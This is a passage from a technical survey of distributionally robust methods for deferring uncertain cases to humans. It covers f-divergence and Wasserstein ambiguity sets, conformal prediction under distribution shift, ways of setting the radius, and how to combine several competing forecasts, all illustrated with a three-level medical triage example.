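ρ = f″(1) · χ² / (2n),

where χ² is a quantile of the chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For large n, the ball then contains the distribution that produced the sample with the chosen confidence. The three-level system has six categories, because a case at each level can succeed or fail. With 1,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, the Kullback-Leibler radius is 11.07/2,000, or about 0.0055, and the worst failure rate is 2.2 percent. This radius covers only the luck of the sample. The earlier shift in shares was about 40 times as large.

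Cauchois and colleagues instead look for variation inside the held-out data. Their first procedure picks thousands of random directions in input space. Along each direction, it finds the slice with the worst coverage among those that hold at least a set share of the data, such as a third. It then sets the threshold so that the worst slice reaches the target coverage in, say, 95 percent of directions. The radius is the value that would have produced that threshold. A faster procedure uses regression to find a single direction along which scores rise, then examines slices along it.

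The resulting radius can be much smaller than the divergence between a slice and the whole sample. A slice with a third of the data has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of log 3, or about 1.1, from the whole. But a ball of that radius also contains the distribution on the hardest third of all cases, whereas a slice mixes easy and hard cases. The method assumes that future shifts will resemble differences already present in the data, and Cauchois and colleagues call it heuristic.

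Their tests partly support the bet. In one, they reweighted nine regression data sets along the direction in which the inputs varied most, and used a fixed chi-square radius of 0.01. Ordinary conformal intervals often fell short of their 95 percent coverage target, even under small shifts. The robust intervals exceeded that target on average in five data sets where the ordinary ones failed. The measured divergences in those five were 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 3.65, all above the radius, so the theorem did not guarantee this success. The robust intervals succeeded because the shifts were less harmful than the worst shifts of the same size.

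They also tested an image classifier on new versions of standard test sets. Recht and colleagues had built two of these by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Ordinary conformal sets contained the right label 88 percent of the time on the new CIFAR-10 images, instead of 95, and 80 percent on the new ImageNet images, instead of 90. Robust sets had higher coverage with all three of the paper's methods for estimating the radius, and were not much larger.

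The two-outcome inequality implies that a shift that raises misses from 5 to 12 percent has a chi-square divergence of at least 0.07²/(0.05 · 0.95), or about 0.10. Even a careful attempt to reproduce a data set can therefore produce a shift large enough to allow 4.1 percent failures in the three-level example.

Other applications leave the radius to the designer. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, used robust conformal thresholds, calibrated on simulator data, to predict whether a drone swarm would complete its task safely. Their guarantee assumes a known upper bound on the divergence between simulated and real flights. They acknowledge that designers often do not know this bound exactly and treat it as a setting to adjust.

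### Separating changes in cases from changes in outcomes

A system can observe its deployment inputs long before anyone labels the outcomes. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) uses these inputs to estimate covariate shift directly, and uses the f-divergence ball only for changes in the distribution of outcomes given an input. Ai and Ren train a classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from held-out ones. The classifier's odds that an input x came from deployment are proportional to the ratio of the deployment distribution to the held-out distribution at x, and this ratio becomes the weight on held-out cases like x. The method then raises the coverage level, as Cauchois and colleagues do, to protect against any such change in outcomes within radius ρ.

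Suppose the three-level system observes the same shift in shares as before. The weights on low, middle and high cases are 0.625, 2.67 and 2. The reweighted failure rate is over budget, so the system defers middle cases too. It then stays within budget even if the outcomes at every level shift by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of up to 0.014.

In a simulation with 50 input variables, Ai and Ren made large prediction errors 59 percent more frequent, a Kullback-Leibler shift of 0.01, and also changed the distribution of the inputs. With ρ set to 0.01, their method came very close to its 90 percent coverage target. A single ball around both kinds of change was far too cautious and often gave infinitely long intervals. For the largest shift in inputs, the joint radius was roughly 0.65, which requires forecast coverage of about 99.994 percent. That quantile is too high to estimate from 1,000 calibration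 scores, so the intervals become infinite.

The same pattern appeared in three applications based on real data, including an income model calibrated in New York and tested in South Dakota. Ordinary conformal prediction and reweighting alone both missed an 80 percent target. The joint ball overshot it, while the combined method came close over a wide range of radii.

The weights are a new source of error. Ai and Ren prove that the possible loss of coverage grows with the error in the estimated weights, which are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. Their second version also models the scores, so a good estimate of either the weights or the scores is enough. Large weights also reduce how much information the data provide. With the weights above, 1,000 held-out cases carry about as much information as 630 unweighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026)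 notes that capping large weights makes the estimate more stable but generally biases it.

### Deferral by density ratio

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) uses reweighting to find the distribution on which a model does best, with a penalty of γ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data. The solution multiplies the probability of each input x by a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ(x)/γ), where ℓ(x) is the model's expected loss on x. This is the worst-case formula with the sign of the exponent reversed. The method finds a second distribution in the same way for the expert, and the system defers on x when the ratio of the first distribution to the second at x is below a threshold.

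Up to a constant, that ratio is exp((expert's loss − model's loss)/γ). It is low exactly when the model's loss exceeds the expert's by enough, so the rule is equivalent to the version of Chow's rule that includes the expert's errors. Computing the exact weights requires the failure probability for every input, but data usually contain only one label per input, so Soen and colleagues weight each labelled example by its own loss and train a scorer to tell the two reweighted samples apart. The operator can then change how often the system defers by moving the threshold, without retraining.

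On clean images, this rule did about as well as the alternatives. When Soen and colleagues corrupted the labels, made some classes rare or trained the expert on a narrow speciality, it usually came first or second. A simpler estimate of the difference between the model's and the expert's accuracy beat it in two settings and failed badly in another. These results are weak evidence about how the rule would perform under a misspecified forecast, because the corruption affected only the training of the model and the expert. The deferral rule was trained and tested on clean data.

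### Cases missing from the forecast

Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and 2 percent of deployment images come from it. The forecast gives those images a probability of zero, so the ratio Q(z)/P(z) is infinite. The Kullback-Leibler and chi-square divergences are therefore infinite, and no ball of finite radius under either divergence contains the deployment distribution. The same problem affects outcomes. If a forecast contains no failures, perhaps because it is just the record of a small sample, the worst failure rate in every such ball is zero.

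Whether a ball can contain new cases depends on how fast f(t) grows. If f(t)/t grows without limit, new cases make the divergence infinite. If it levels off, they add only a finite amount. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the term "popping" for a worst case that gives positive probability to a scenario absent from the forecast. Total variation allows it. So does the Kullback-Leibler divergence with P and Q exchanged, and so does Neyman's chi-square, which divides each squared difference by Q(z) instead of P(z). These are the worst failure rates at a radius of 0.1:

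| Divergence | New cases possible | Forecast rate 1% | Forecast rate 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | No | 8.0% | 0% |
| Chi-square | No | 4.1% | 0% |
| Total variation | Yes | 11% | 10% |
| Kullback-Leibler, exchanged | Yes | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| Neyman chi-square | Yes | 10.8% | 9.1% |

The drawback, shown in the last column, is that a ball that admits new cases requires the designers to assume that the system acts on all of them and always fails. With a 1.5 percent budget, the only safe rule for any radius above about 0.015 is then to defer everything. A reliable detector of unfamiliar inputs would help if the designers also trusted the failure rates on familiar ones, because the system could defer whatever the detector flagged.

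Another way to cover new kinds of input is to describe cases more coarsely. Cauchois and colleagues state their guarantee for the distribution of scores, so it can hold for new kinds of input whose scores fall in a familiar range. Suppose the system acts on all the images from the new scanner and fails on half of them, raising the overall failure rate from 1 to about 2 percent. If each case is described only as a success or failure, a Kullback-Leibler ball with a radius of only about 0.004 covers this change. But a designer who has never seen the new images has no data from which to choose that radius.

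Fine detail causes the opposite problem. No two X-rays are identical pixel by pixel, so a forecast made up of 1,000 stored images gives almost every future image a probability of zero, even if nothing at the hospital has changed. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that an f-divergence ball around a finite sample can contain a continuous distribution only if it contains every distribution. They therefore let the sampled cases move a short distance as well as change in weight, which allows them to bound the probability that any available decision turns out worse than its calculated worst case.

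## Wasserstein balls: guarding against cases that move

An f-divergence ignores how similar cases are. If a new scanner makes every X-ray slightly brighter, the new images are as far from the old ones as images of pure noise would be. The Wasserstein distance counts a small change as small. To use it, the designer first chooses a ground metric d(z, z′), which sets the cost of turning case z into case z′. A transport plan π(z, z′) then lists how much probability moves from each z to each z′. The amounts leaving z must add up to P(z), and the amounts arriving at z′ must add up to Q(z′). The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

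W(P, Q) = minimum over π of Σ π(z, z′) · d(z, z′).

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) compares finding the Wasserstein distance between two distributions to reshaping one pile of dirt into another with the least work. It traces optimal transport theory to Monge in 1781 and Kantorovich in 1942.

Suppose adjacent levels in the running example (low, middle and high) are one unit apart. One optimal plan for changing their shares from 80, 15 and 5 percent to 50, 40 and 10 percent moves 25 percentage points of probability from low to middle and 5 from low to high. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.25 · 1 + 0.05 · 2 = 0.35.

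The most harmful shift within that radius is different. Suppose again that a case takes on the failure rate of its new level. Moving a high case to middle takes it away from the human reviewer and adds 4 points of failure per unit of distance, while moving a low case to middle adds 3.5. The worst plan therefore moves all the high cases first, at a cost of 0.05, and spends the other 0.30 on low cases. The unreviewed failure rate becomes

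1.0% + 0.05 · 4% + 0.30 · 3.5% = 2.25%.

The real shift gave 1.85 percent. It was less harmful because part of its distance came from raising cases to the high level, where humans review them.

### The dual and the slope bound

With many kinds of case, listing every plan is impractical, and a dual form again replaces the search with a simpler one. Take any plan that costs at most ε, the radius, and any λ ≥ 0. The expected loss in deployment is

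Σ π(z, z′) · L(z′) = Σ π(z, z′) · [ L(z′) − λ · d(z, z′) ] + λ · Σ π(z, z′) · d(z, z′).

The last term is at most λε. Each bracket is at most its largest value over all destinations z′, so

worst expected loss ≤ λε + Σ P(z) · max over z′ of [ L(z′) − λ · d(z, z′) ].

Here λ is a penalty per unit of movement. Kuhn and colleagues give the conditions under which the smallest value of the right-hand side equals the worst expected loss. In the example, the smallest value occurs at λ = 3.5 points. A low case then counts as 0.5 whether it stays or moves to middle, a middle case counts as 4, and a high case counts as 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. The average is 1.025, and adding 3.5 · 0.35 gives 2.25 percent, as before.

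Computing the Wasserstein distance can be intractable when one of the distributions is continuous. Computing the worst case over a ball is often easier, because for many losses it reduces to a convex optimization problem of manageable size. If the ball is centered on a sample of N cases and a worst distribution exists, there is one with at most N + 1 points.

A simpler bound needs no optimization. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, then moving probability by an average distance of ε raises the expected loss by at most Kε. In the example, the steepest change is 4 points, between middle and high, so the bound is 1.0 + 4 · 0.35 = 2.4 percent, close to the exact 2.25. The exact calculation shows that the system stays within its 1.5 percent budget up to a radius of about 0.136, while the simpler bound shows this only up to 0.125.

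### The jump at the threshold

The slope is this gentle only because each level has a single average failure rate. Suppose instead that a software update lowers some risk scores while the patients stay the same, so each case keeps its own outcome when its score moves. About 1.5 percent of all cases are high-risk ones on which the system would fail, and each becomes an unreviewed failure if its score drops to middle. Moving a third of them uses up the remaining 0.5 points of the budget. This takes a radius of only 0.005, about one twenty-seventh of what the system could tolerate before. At a radius of 0.015, all of them can drop to middle, and the failure rate is 2.5 percent, the same as if the system never deferred.

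Most systems have a continuous score, with no gap between levels. The loss on a case that would fail jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so its slope there is infinite and the slope bound is useless. The damage depends instead on how much probability lies near the threshold. Moving a share m of cases by at least d costs at least m · d, so with a budget of ε, at most ε/d of the probability can move that far. For any margin d, therefore,

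worst unreviewed failure rate ≤ forecast rate + share of deferred failures within d of the threshold + ε/d,

where deferred failures are the cases the system defers but would have failed on.

In the three-level example, if the threshold is just above the middle scores, every deferred failure is one unit away. If the deferred failures were instead spread evenly over the unit above the threshold, the nearest third would have to move only a sixth of a unit on average, and a radius of about 0.0008 would be enough to use up the budget.

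In general, the limit on the share of deferred failures that can cross the threshold grows with the square root of the radius ε. If these failures have a density of at most B per unit of score, a share m of them must extend at least m/B above the threshold. Moving them across requires a Wasserstein distance of at least m²/(2B), so the share that crosses is at most √(2Bε). Making the radius a hundred times smaller therefore lowers this limit only tenfold.

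A designer can gain some protection by placing the threshold at the bottom of a gap in the scores. If the threshold were halfway between the middle and high scores, a deferred failure would need to move only half a unit to cross it, and a radius of 0.0025 would already use up the budget. The drawback of a threshold just above the middle scores is that small upward movements send middle cases to humans, which adds reviews but no failures.

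Another option is to use a stricter distance. The type-p Wasserstein distance raises d(z, z′) to the power p before averaging, then takes the p-th root, so at most (ε/d)^p of the probability can cross a margin of d. With a radius of 0.1 and a margin of 1, that is 10 percent for type 1 and 1 percent for type 2. In a type-∞ ball, no case can move further than ε, so none can cross that margin. But a stricter distance also excludes more shifts, and a type-∞ ball of radius 0.1 gives no protection if even one case in a thousand moves by a full unit.

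### A level that the forecast left out

Suppose 2 percent of deployment cases belong to a fourth level, extreme, which lies one unit above high and has a forecast probability of zero. The Kullback-Leibler and chi-square divergences are then infinite. The Wasserstein distance is 0.02 if the extreme cases replace high ones, and 0.06 if they replace low ones. Total variation is 0.02 either way.

Kuhn and colleagues count this among the advantages of Wasserstein balls, because a small amount of probability can move to any possible case, including disastrous ones that the sample missed. The designer still has to guess what the system would do in such cases and how often it would fail. If the system defers extreme cases, the worst rate at a radius of 0.35 stays at 2.25%. But it might act on them, perhaps because its risk score is meaningless there. If it does and fails on 60% of them, the worst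 plan moves every high and middle case to the new level, which uses exactly the full radius, and the unreviewed failure rate is 0.4% + 0.20 · 60% = 12.4%.

### Small movements everywhere and large ones in a few places

Some changes in deployment, such as sensor noise, alter every case slightly, while others, such as wrong labels, alter a few cases completely. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of distributions that allows both. Every case may first move by up to ε, and then a fraction ρ of the probability may move anywhere. The set reduces to a total variation ball when ε = 0 and to a type-∞ Wasserstein ball when ρ = 0.

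Conformal prediction uses only the distribution of scores, so the first step is to translate a shift in the data into a shift in the scores. If the score changes by at most k per unit of distance in the data, a set with parameters ε and ρ in the data becomes one with parameters kε and ρ in the scores. The problem is then one-dimensional, however complicated the inputs are. From here on, ε measures movement in the scores.

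Suppose a fraction F(q) of scores is at most q under the forecast. In the worst case, every score rises by ε and a further fraction ρ moves from below q to above it, which leaves F(q − ε) − ρ at or below q. To restore coverage of 1 − α, the method replaces the 1 − α quantile of the held-out scores with the 1 − α + ρ quantile, then adds ε. With 1,000 held-out scores, a 90 percent target and ρ = 0.05, ordinary conformal prediction uses the 901st smallest score as its threshold. The robust method, with its finite-sample correction, uses the 952nd plus ε. Once ρ reaches α, no finite threshold can guarantee the target coverage.

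The same reasoning works for a risk budget. Suppose small movements change a case's estimated risk but not its outcome. A system that acts below a threshold τ may then face failures with forecast scores of up to τ + ε, plus a fraction ρ of arbitrary ones. With k(τ) again counting the held-out cases that score at most τ and fail, the conformal condition becomes

(k(τ + ε) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α − ρ.

In the three-level example with 1,000 held-out cases, any ε below one unit leaves the number of failures at 10, and the system can still act on low and middle cases if ρ is at most 0.4 percent. If ε is one unit, high cases can look like middle ones, and the number of failures rises to 25. The system must then act only on low cases, because middle cases can look like low ones but high cases cannot.

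Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a large set of photographs. They added random noise to every pixel and replaced some labels with neighbouring ones. In the three settings, the noise was at most 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and the share of labels replaced was 1, 2.5 and 5 percent, respectively. Over 30 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction fell further below its 90 percent coverage target as the shift grew. The new method and the chi-square version by Cauchois and colleagues both met the target in every setting. The new method's prediction sets were about the same size as the chi-square ones on ImageNet and clearly smaller on MNIST.

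The test favored both methods. Aolaritei and colleagues tuned the chi-square radius separately for each shift, and set ρ = p and ε = 2u for their own method. The factor of 2 replaces k, the steepness of the score. An estimate of the true k gave too loose a bound, so they chose a smaller value that worked in the tests, but the theorem does not cover that choice. The score is the negative logarithm of a label's probability, so in the hardest setting, where ε is 2, the method admits labels about one-seventh as probable as the threshold would otherwise allow.

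A third test used a real shift, with wildlife photographs from the iWildCam dataset taken by cameras in new places. Aolaritei and colleagues tried values of ε from 0 to 2 and of ρ from 0 to 2 percent. The best combinations reached 90 percent coverage with sets of about 7 of the 182 possible classes. Some relied mostly on ε and others mostly on ρ, so the designer need not know which kind of shift to expect. But finding them required labelled photographs from the new cameras, which a designer would not have before deployment. Aolaritei and colleagues leave automatic estimation of the two parameters to later work.

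### Training a model whose scores move less

A designer can also try to reduce the shift in scores instead of guarding against it. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version of the square-root bound. If the held-out scores have a density of at most B, coverage in deployment differs from its target by at most √(2BW), where W is the distance between the held-out and deployment scores.

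This bound is loose for small shifts. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving all of them up by 0.01 lowers coverage by about one percentage point, but the bound allows 14. The bound guarantees a change of no more than 0.5 points only if the distance is below 0.0000125.

Xu and colleagues use the bound mainly to guide training. They split the distance into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to changes in the outcomes for given inputs. They handle the first part by reweighting the held-out scores to match the deployment inputs. For the second, they assume that deployment is an unknown mixture of several known sources, such as different groups of traffic sensors. During training, they reweight the held-out scores to match each source's inputs, then add the Wasserstein distance between these and the source's own scores to the model's ordinary prediction loss. This trains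 the model to make errors of similar size in every source.

On six data sets covering aircraft noise, traffic speeds and the spread of epidemics, the method reduced the average difference between actual and target coverage to 3.2 percentage points. Its prediction intervals were on average 37 percent smaller than those of a worst-case method, which kept its coverage guarantee. The intervals were larger than those of ordinary conformal prediction, because the penalty makes the model's predictions less accurate. The method does not guarantee that coverage will stay above the target, and an error of 3.2 points is more than twice a 1.5 percent risk budget.

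Xu and colleagues used the same data sets to compare distances. For each test set, they averaged the coverage error over targets from 10 to 90 percent. They then checked how well each distance ranked the test sets by that error, using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match.

| Data set | Wasserstein | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft noise | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
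| Traffic, PeMSD4 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Traffic, PeMSD8 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Traffic, Seattle | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Epidemics, United States | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Epidemics, Japan | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The Wasserstein distance came first on five of the six, but the measure of error favours it. In one dimension, the distance equals the gap between the two cumulative distributions, added up over all scores. A risk budget of 1.5 percent depends on the gap at a single point far out in the tail, and the experiment did not test how well any of the distances predicts that gap.

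### Moving the centre as well as widening the ball

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh et al., 2026) applies type-∞ Wasserstein balls to a simulated vehicle that must avoid two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. The planner predicts where the obstacles will go, draws a region around each prediction, and looks for a route that avoids these regions. Conformal prediction sets the size of the regions from past prediction errors.

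Much of the protection comes from updating the forecast. The vehicle watches the obstacles briefly and measures how fast they move sideways. A generative model trained on several kinds of traffic then produces artificial prediction errors typical of that speed, and the planner calibrates on those. The ball only has to cover the difference between the artificial and real errors, so its radius can be smaller than if it had to cover every kind of traffic. The planner adds the radius to the conformal threshold, which enlarges the regions.

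Rahaman and colleagues compared four versions in ten environments, five of which were not in the generative model's training data. With a 90 percent target, the version calibrated on a single fixed environment often failed when it planned the whole route at the start. Artificial errors alone did not prevent violations either. Both versions with a Wasserstein margin kept coverage at the target and had almost no collisions. When the vehicle replanned at every step, even the versions without a margin collided less often, including where their regions missed the obstacles more often than the target allowed. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence that the regions are valid.

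The two robust versions differed in how they set the radius. One estimated it from a few observations of the test environment. The other used a theoretical bound on the generative model's error, but that bound is on the type-2 distance, which can be small even when the type-∞ distance is large. For example, if 1 percent of errors grow by one unit, the type-2 distance is 0.1 and the type-∞ distance is 1.

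The safety theorem also assumes that the planner finds a safe route at every step, which is harder when the regions are larger. The vehicle in the study can't defer to a human, but for a system that can, an obvious time to do so would be when the planner finds no safe route.

### Choosing the ground metric

Different ground metrics can give very different guarantees. In the three-level example, the guarantee depends mainly on what happens to a case's outcome when the case moves.

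| What the ground metric allows | Worst rate at radius 0.35 | Radius that uses up the budget |
|---|---|---|
| A moved case takes on the failure rate of its new level | 2.25% | 0.136 |
| A moved case keeps its outcome | 2.5% | 0.005 |
| Turning a success into a failure costs as much as ten levels | 5.85% | 0.005 |
| Turning a success into a failure costs as much as one level | 36% | 0.005 |

In the last two rows, changing a case's outcome also adds to the distance. The second row leaves out more shifts than the third, although it looks safer. If outcomes can never change, the ball excludes every shift that alters the share of cases on which the system would fail. The earlier shift raises that share from 2.5 to 4.85 percent, so its distance under this metric is infinite.

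The worst rate also depends on how the designer spaces the levels. If the levels are placed at their failure rates of 0.5, 4 and 30 percent instead of one unit apart, the distance of the earlier shift becomes 0.30 · 3.5 + 0.05 · 26 = 2.35. The worst rate within that radius is 3.35 percent, up from 2.25 percent with even spacing. More than half of the new distance comes from the harmless step of moving cases to the high level, and the worst plan can use all of it to move low cases to the middle level.

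Outcomes measured in money have a more natural scale. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (Kido, 2022) considers a state that must use another state's experiment to decide who should join an employment programme. The ground metric is the change in a person's earnings, so officials can think of the radius as an average amount of money. The ball can include earnings that never occurred in the experiment, but only for types of people the experiment covered. In data from welfare-to-work programmes of the early 1980s, the robust rule did better in the new population than a rule that assumed people would respond as before.

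The details of the Wasserstein set can reverse a conclusion. Adjaho and Christensen studied nearly the same problem as Kido at the same time, but with a different set. Their results implied that reweighting the experiment to match the new population was robust, whereas Kido found that it is not always.

For images, the difference between pixels is a poor metric because it tracks risk poorly. Shifting an X-ray sideways by a few pixels changes almost every value but hardly affects the diagnosis, while a small tumour matters a great deal even though it changes few values. Measuring movement in the system's risk score avoids this problem, but the designer then has to judge how far a new scanner or a new group of patients could move the scores, and the distance between images no longer helps with that.

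### Setting the radius

As with f-divergence balls, the radius can be set from the sample size. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the distance between a sample of N cases with m features and the distribution it came from shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m). With ten features, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data, and for raw images no realistic sample is enough.

One-dimensional scores are far easier to handle. For the three levels, random samples of 1,000 cases are on average about 0.016 away from the true shares. A concentration inequality that Xu and colleagues use limits how often a sample is much farther away than that. Rescaled to levels that span two units, the inequality adds about 0.077 to the average distance for 95 percent confidence. The radius is then 0.093 and the worst failure rate is about 1.35 percent, which is within the budget. This assumes that the designers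 know the failure rate at each level.

Cross-validation usually gives a smaller radius than a general inequality does. The designer holds out part of the data, uses the rest to make the decision at several radii, and keeps the radius whose decision performs best on the held-out part. Repeating this with different parts held out reduces the influence of chance. The chosen radius suits the particular decision better, but it no longer comes with the stated confidence level.

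Neither method covers a real difference between the sample and deployment. As Kido points out, a radius for sampling error should shrink to zero as data accumulate, while a radius for a difference between populations should not. Ordinary cross-validation cannot reveal such a difference, because every part of the data comes from the same place. Setting aside whole hospitals or years is more informative. If the shares at the most unusual of ten hospitals are 0.2 away from those at the other nine, a radius of 0.2 is a reasonable start, but the system could then no longer act on middle cases, since the budget allows only 0.136. Even 0.2 may be too small, because the eleventh hospital may be more unusual than any of the ten.

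## Deferring when several forecasts compete

A designer with data from ten hospitals can use the differences between them to set a radius, or can treat each hospital as a separate forecast. How to act on several forecasts depends mainly on whether they are rival estimates of one population or accurate descriptions of different populations, any of which could appear in deployment.

### Two forecasts for one system

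Suppose the three-level system has two forecasts. The first, based on records from an outpatient clinic, is that 80 percent of cases will be low, 15 percent middle and 5 percent high. The second, based on records from an emergency department, is 50, 40 and 10 percent. The failure rates at each level are the same in both places, and the budget is still 1.5 percent.

Designers who pick the clinic forecast let the system act on all low and middle cases. This is safe only if that forecast is correct, because the unreviewed failure rate in the emergency department would be 1.85 percent.

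Averaging the forecasts with equal weights gives shares of 65, 27.5 and 7.5 percent. Acting on low and middle cases then has a forecast failure rate of 1.425 percent, so the average leads to the same rule as the clinic forecast and the same 1.85 percent failure rate in the emergency department. Averaging suits a designer who knows the proportions in which the two groups will arrive. The rule stays within budget as long as emergency patients make up no more than 59 percent of all patients.

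To stay within budget under either forecast, the system can act on a random 78 percent of middle cases, as with the earlier shift to the emergency department's shares, and leave the other 22 percent to humans. The same rule covers every mixture of the two forecasts. For a fixed rule, the failure rate Σ Q(z) · L(z) is linear in the distribution Q, so if a share w of patients comes from the emergency department, the rate is

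(1 − w) · 0.87% + w · 1.5%,

which never exceeds 1.5 percent. This is the same fact that lets Γ-minimax ignore mixtures of the priors on a list. It would still hold if the forecasts disagreed about failure rates as well as shares.

| Rule based on | Middle cases reviewed | All cases reviewed (clinic / emergency) | Unreviewed failure rate (clinic / emergency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic forecast, or the equal average | 0% | 5% / 10% | 1.0% / 1.85% |
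| The worse forecast, or every mixture | 22% | 8.3% / 18.8% | 0.87% / 1.5% |
| Every mixture, without a lottery | 100% | 20% / 50% | 0.4% / 0.25% |
| Distributions within 0.15 of both forecasts | 2% | 5.3% / 10.8% | 0.99% / 1.82% |

If the clinic forecast is right, protecting against the other forecast adds 3.3 percentage points to the share of cases that humans review. Without a lottery or a finer risk score, it adds 15 points.

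### Keeping only distributions close to every forecast

In the last row of the table, the designer treats the two sets of records as imperfect evidence about a single population. The designer draws a ball around each forecast and guards only against distributions that lie in all the balls. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this fusion.

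The two forecasts are 0.30 apart in total variation, so balls with a radius of 0.15 only just touch. Every distribution in both balls has 65 percent low cases and between 25 and 30 percent middle cases. Acting on all low and middle cases gives a failure rate of at most 0.65 · 0.5% + 0.30 · 4% = 1.525%, whereas the rate could reach 2.4% under the emergency ball alone. Reviewing 2 percent of middle cases brings the 1.525% bound within budget.

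This saving comes from ruling out both original forecasts, since each is twice the radius away from the other. If the emergency forecast is exactly right, the failure rate is 1.82 percent. Keeping both forecasts in the set requires radii of at least 0.30. Because the balls are convex, their intersection then also contains every mixture, so the rule must be at least as cautious as the one for mixtures. In this case it must review 32 percent of middle cases instead of 22.

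With many kinds of case, the worst distribution in an intersection is hard to find. The known exact methods for Wasserstein balls around samples consider every combination of one point from each sample, which for three samples of 1,000 means a billion combinations. Şen and colleagues instead split the loss between the balls. If λ₁(z) + λ₂(z) is at least L(z) for every z, then for any Q in both balls

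expected loss under Q ≤ (worst average of λ₁ in ball 1) + (worst average of λ₂ in ball 2).

In the example, the best split assigns failures on middle cases to the clinic ball, which limits middle cases to 30 percent, and failures on low cases to the emergency ball, which limits low cases to 65 percent. The worst-case losses from the two parts add up to the exact answer, 1.525 percent. Assigning half of the loss to each ball instead gives the average of the two separate worst cases, 1.99 percent.

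Şen and colleagues keep the problem manageable by giving each ball a fixed share of the loss, plus linear and quadratic corrections that cancel across the balls. They prove that the resulting bound is never looser than the one from fixed shares alone. The bound is exact for quadratic losses over type-2 Wasserstein balls around Gaussian forecasts with nondegenerate covariances. When they trained a classifier from noisy summary statistics, their method came about twice as close to the best possible result as training on a single source's set did.

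If the radii in the example add up to less than 0.30, the balls do not overlap, so no distribution is consistent with both forecasts. The worst-case loss over an empty set is minus infinity by convention, so every rule meets the budget, even one that never defers. An optimizer that does not check for overlap would return that rule when the forecasts disagree most.

The check is easy with three levels but not in general. For type-2 Wasserstein balls, it is NP-hard when the number of sources and the dimension can both grow. The bound can also stay finite even if the intersection is empty. A designer can force the balls to overlap by choosing a central distribution and making each ball's radius at least the distance from its forecast to that distribution, but this doesn't show that the true distribution lies in the overlap. For Kullback-Leibler and chi-square balls around forecasts with no cases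 in common, no radius is large enough to create an overlap. A simpler option for a system that can defer is to hand cases to humans until someone finds out which source is wrong.

Intersection makes most sense when the forecasts have different weaknesses. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2024) intersects a Wasserstein ball around a nonparametric estimate with one around a parametric estimate. The nonparametric estimate is reliable where past data are plentiful but unstable elsewhere, while the parametric estimate extrapolates better but may assume the wrong formula. The combination performed well in tests on income prediction and investment portfolios.

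### Conformal prediction for every mixture

Held-out samples from several sources can give the protection against mixtures without a written forecast. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) starts by calculating a p-value for each candidate answer under each source. This p-value is the share of the source's held-out cases, counting the new one, that look at least as unusual as the new input would with that answer. Ordinary conformal prediction keeps every answer whose p-value is at least α. The max-p method keeps an answer if its largest p-value across the sources is at least α.

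The largest p-value reaches α exactly when at least one of them does, so the max-p set is the union of the single-source sets. If the new case comes from source k, the union includes that source's set, which contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. If the case comes from a mixture, coverage is a weighted average of the coverage under each source, so it is also at least 1 − α. The theorem holds if each source's held-out cases are independent draws from that source, the scores come from separate training data, and the new case is an independent draw from a source or a mixture. Building the set does not require knowing which source a case came from, and outcome probabilities may differ between sources.

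If a robot asks for help whenever its prediction set has more than one answer, taking the union of its sources' sets makes it ask when the sources disagree. For example, if one source's set contains only the metal bowl and another's contains only the plastic bowl, the union contains both, so the robot asks.

A similar argument applies to a risk budget. The designer runs conformal risk control on each source separately and uses the strictest threshold, which meets the budget for every source and every mixture. With 1,000 held-out cases from each department, the emergency sample would contain about 18 or 19 failures on low and middle cases. The budget allows 14, so the system would defer all middle cases in both departments.

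A union can be much larger than it needs to be. Suppose the coverage target is 65 percent and a certain kind of scan can have these causes:

| Hospital | Pneumonia | Collapsed lung | Tumour | Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 29% | 31% | 0% |
| Second | 40% | 29% | 0% | 31% |

The most probable pair of answers is pneumonia and tumour at the first hospital and pneumonia and fluid at the second, so the union of the two pairs has three answers. Pneumonia and collapsed lung are only two answers, and their combined probability reaches 69 percent at each hospital.

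Yang and Jin derived the smallest set in general. Let f_k(y) be the probability of answer y under source k for a given input. The optimal set contains the answers for which

Σ λ_k · f_k(y) > 1,

where the weight λ_k is positive only for sources whose coverage is exactly 1 − α. Answers with a sum of exactly 1 may need a lottery. The method estimates the probabilities and weights from training data, uses the weighted sum as a common score for all sources, and then applies max-p. If the true densities and estimated weights are bounded and the estimates converge uniformly, the size of the set approaches the optimum, apart from ties. Poor estimates make the sets larger but do not affect the coverage guarantee.

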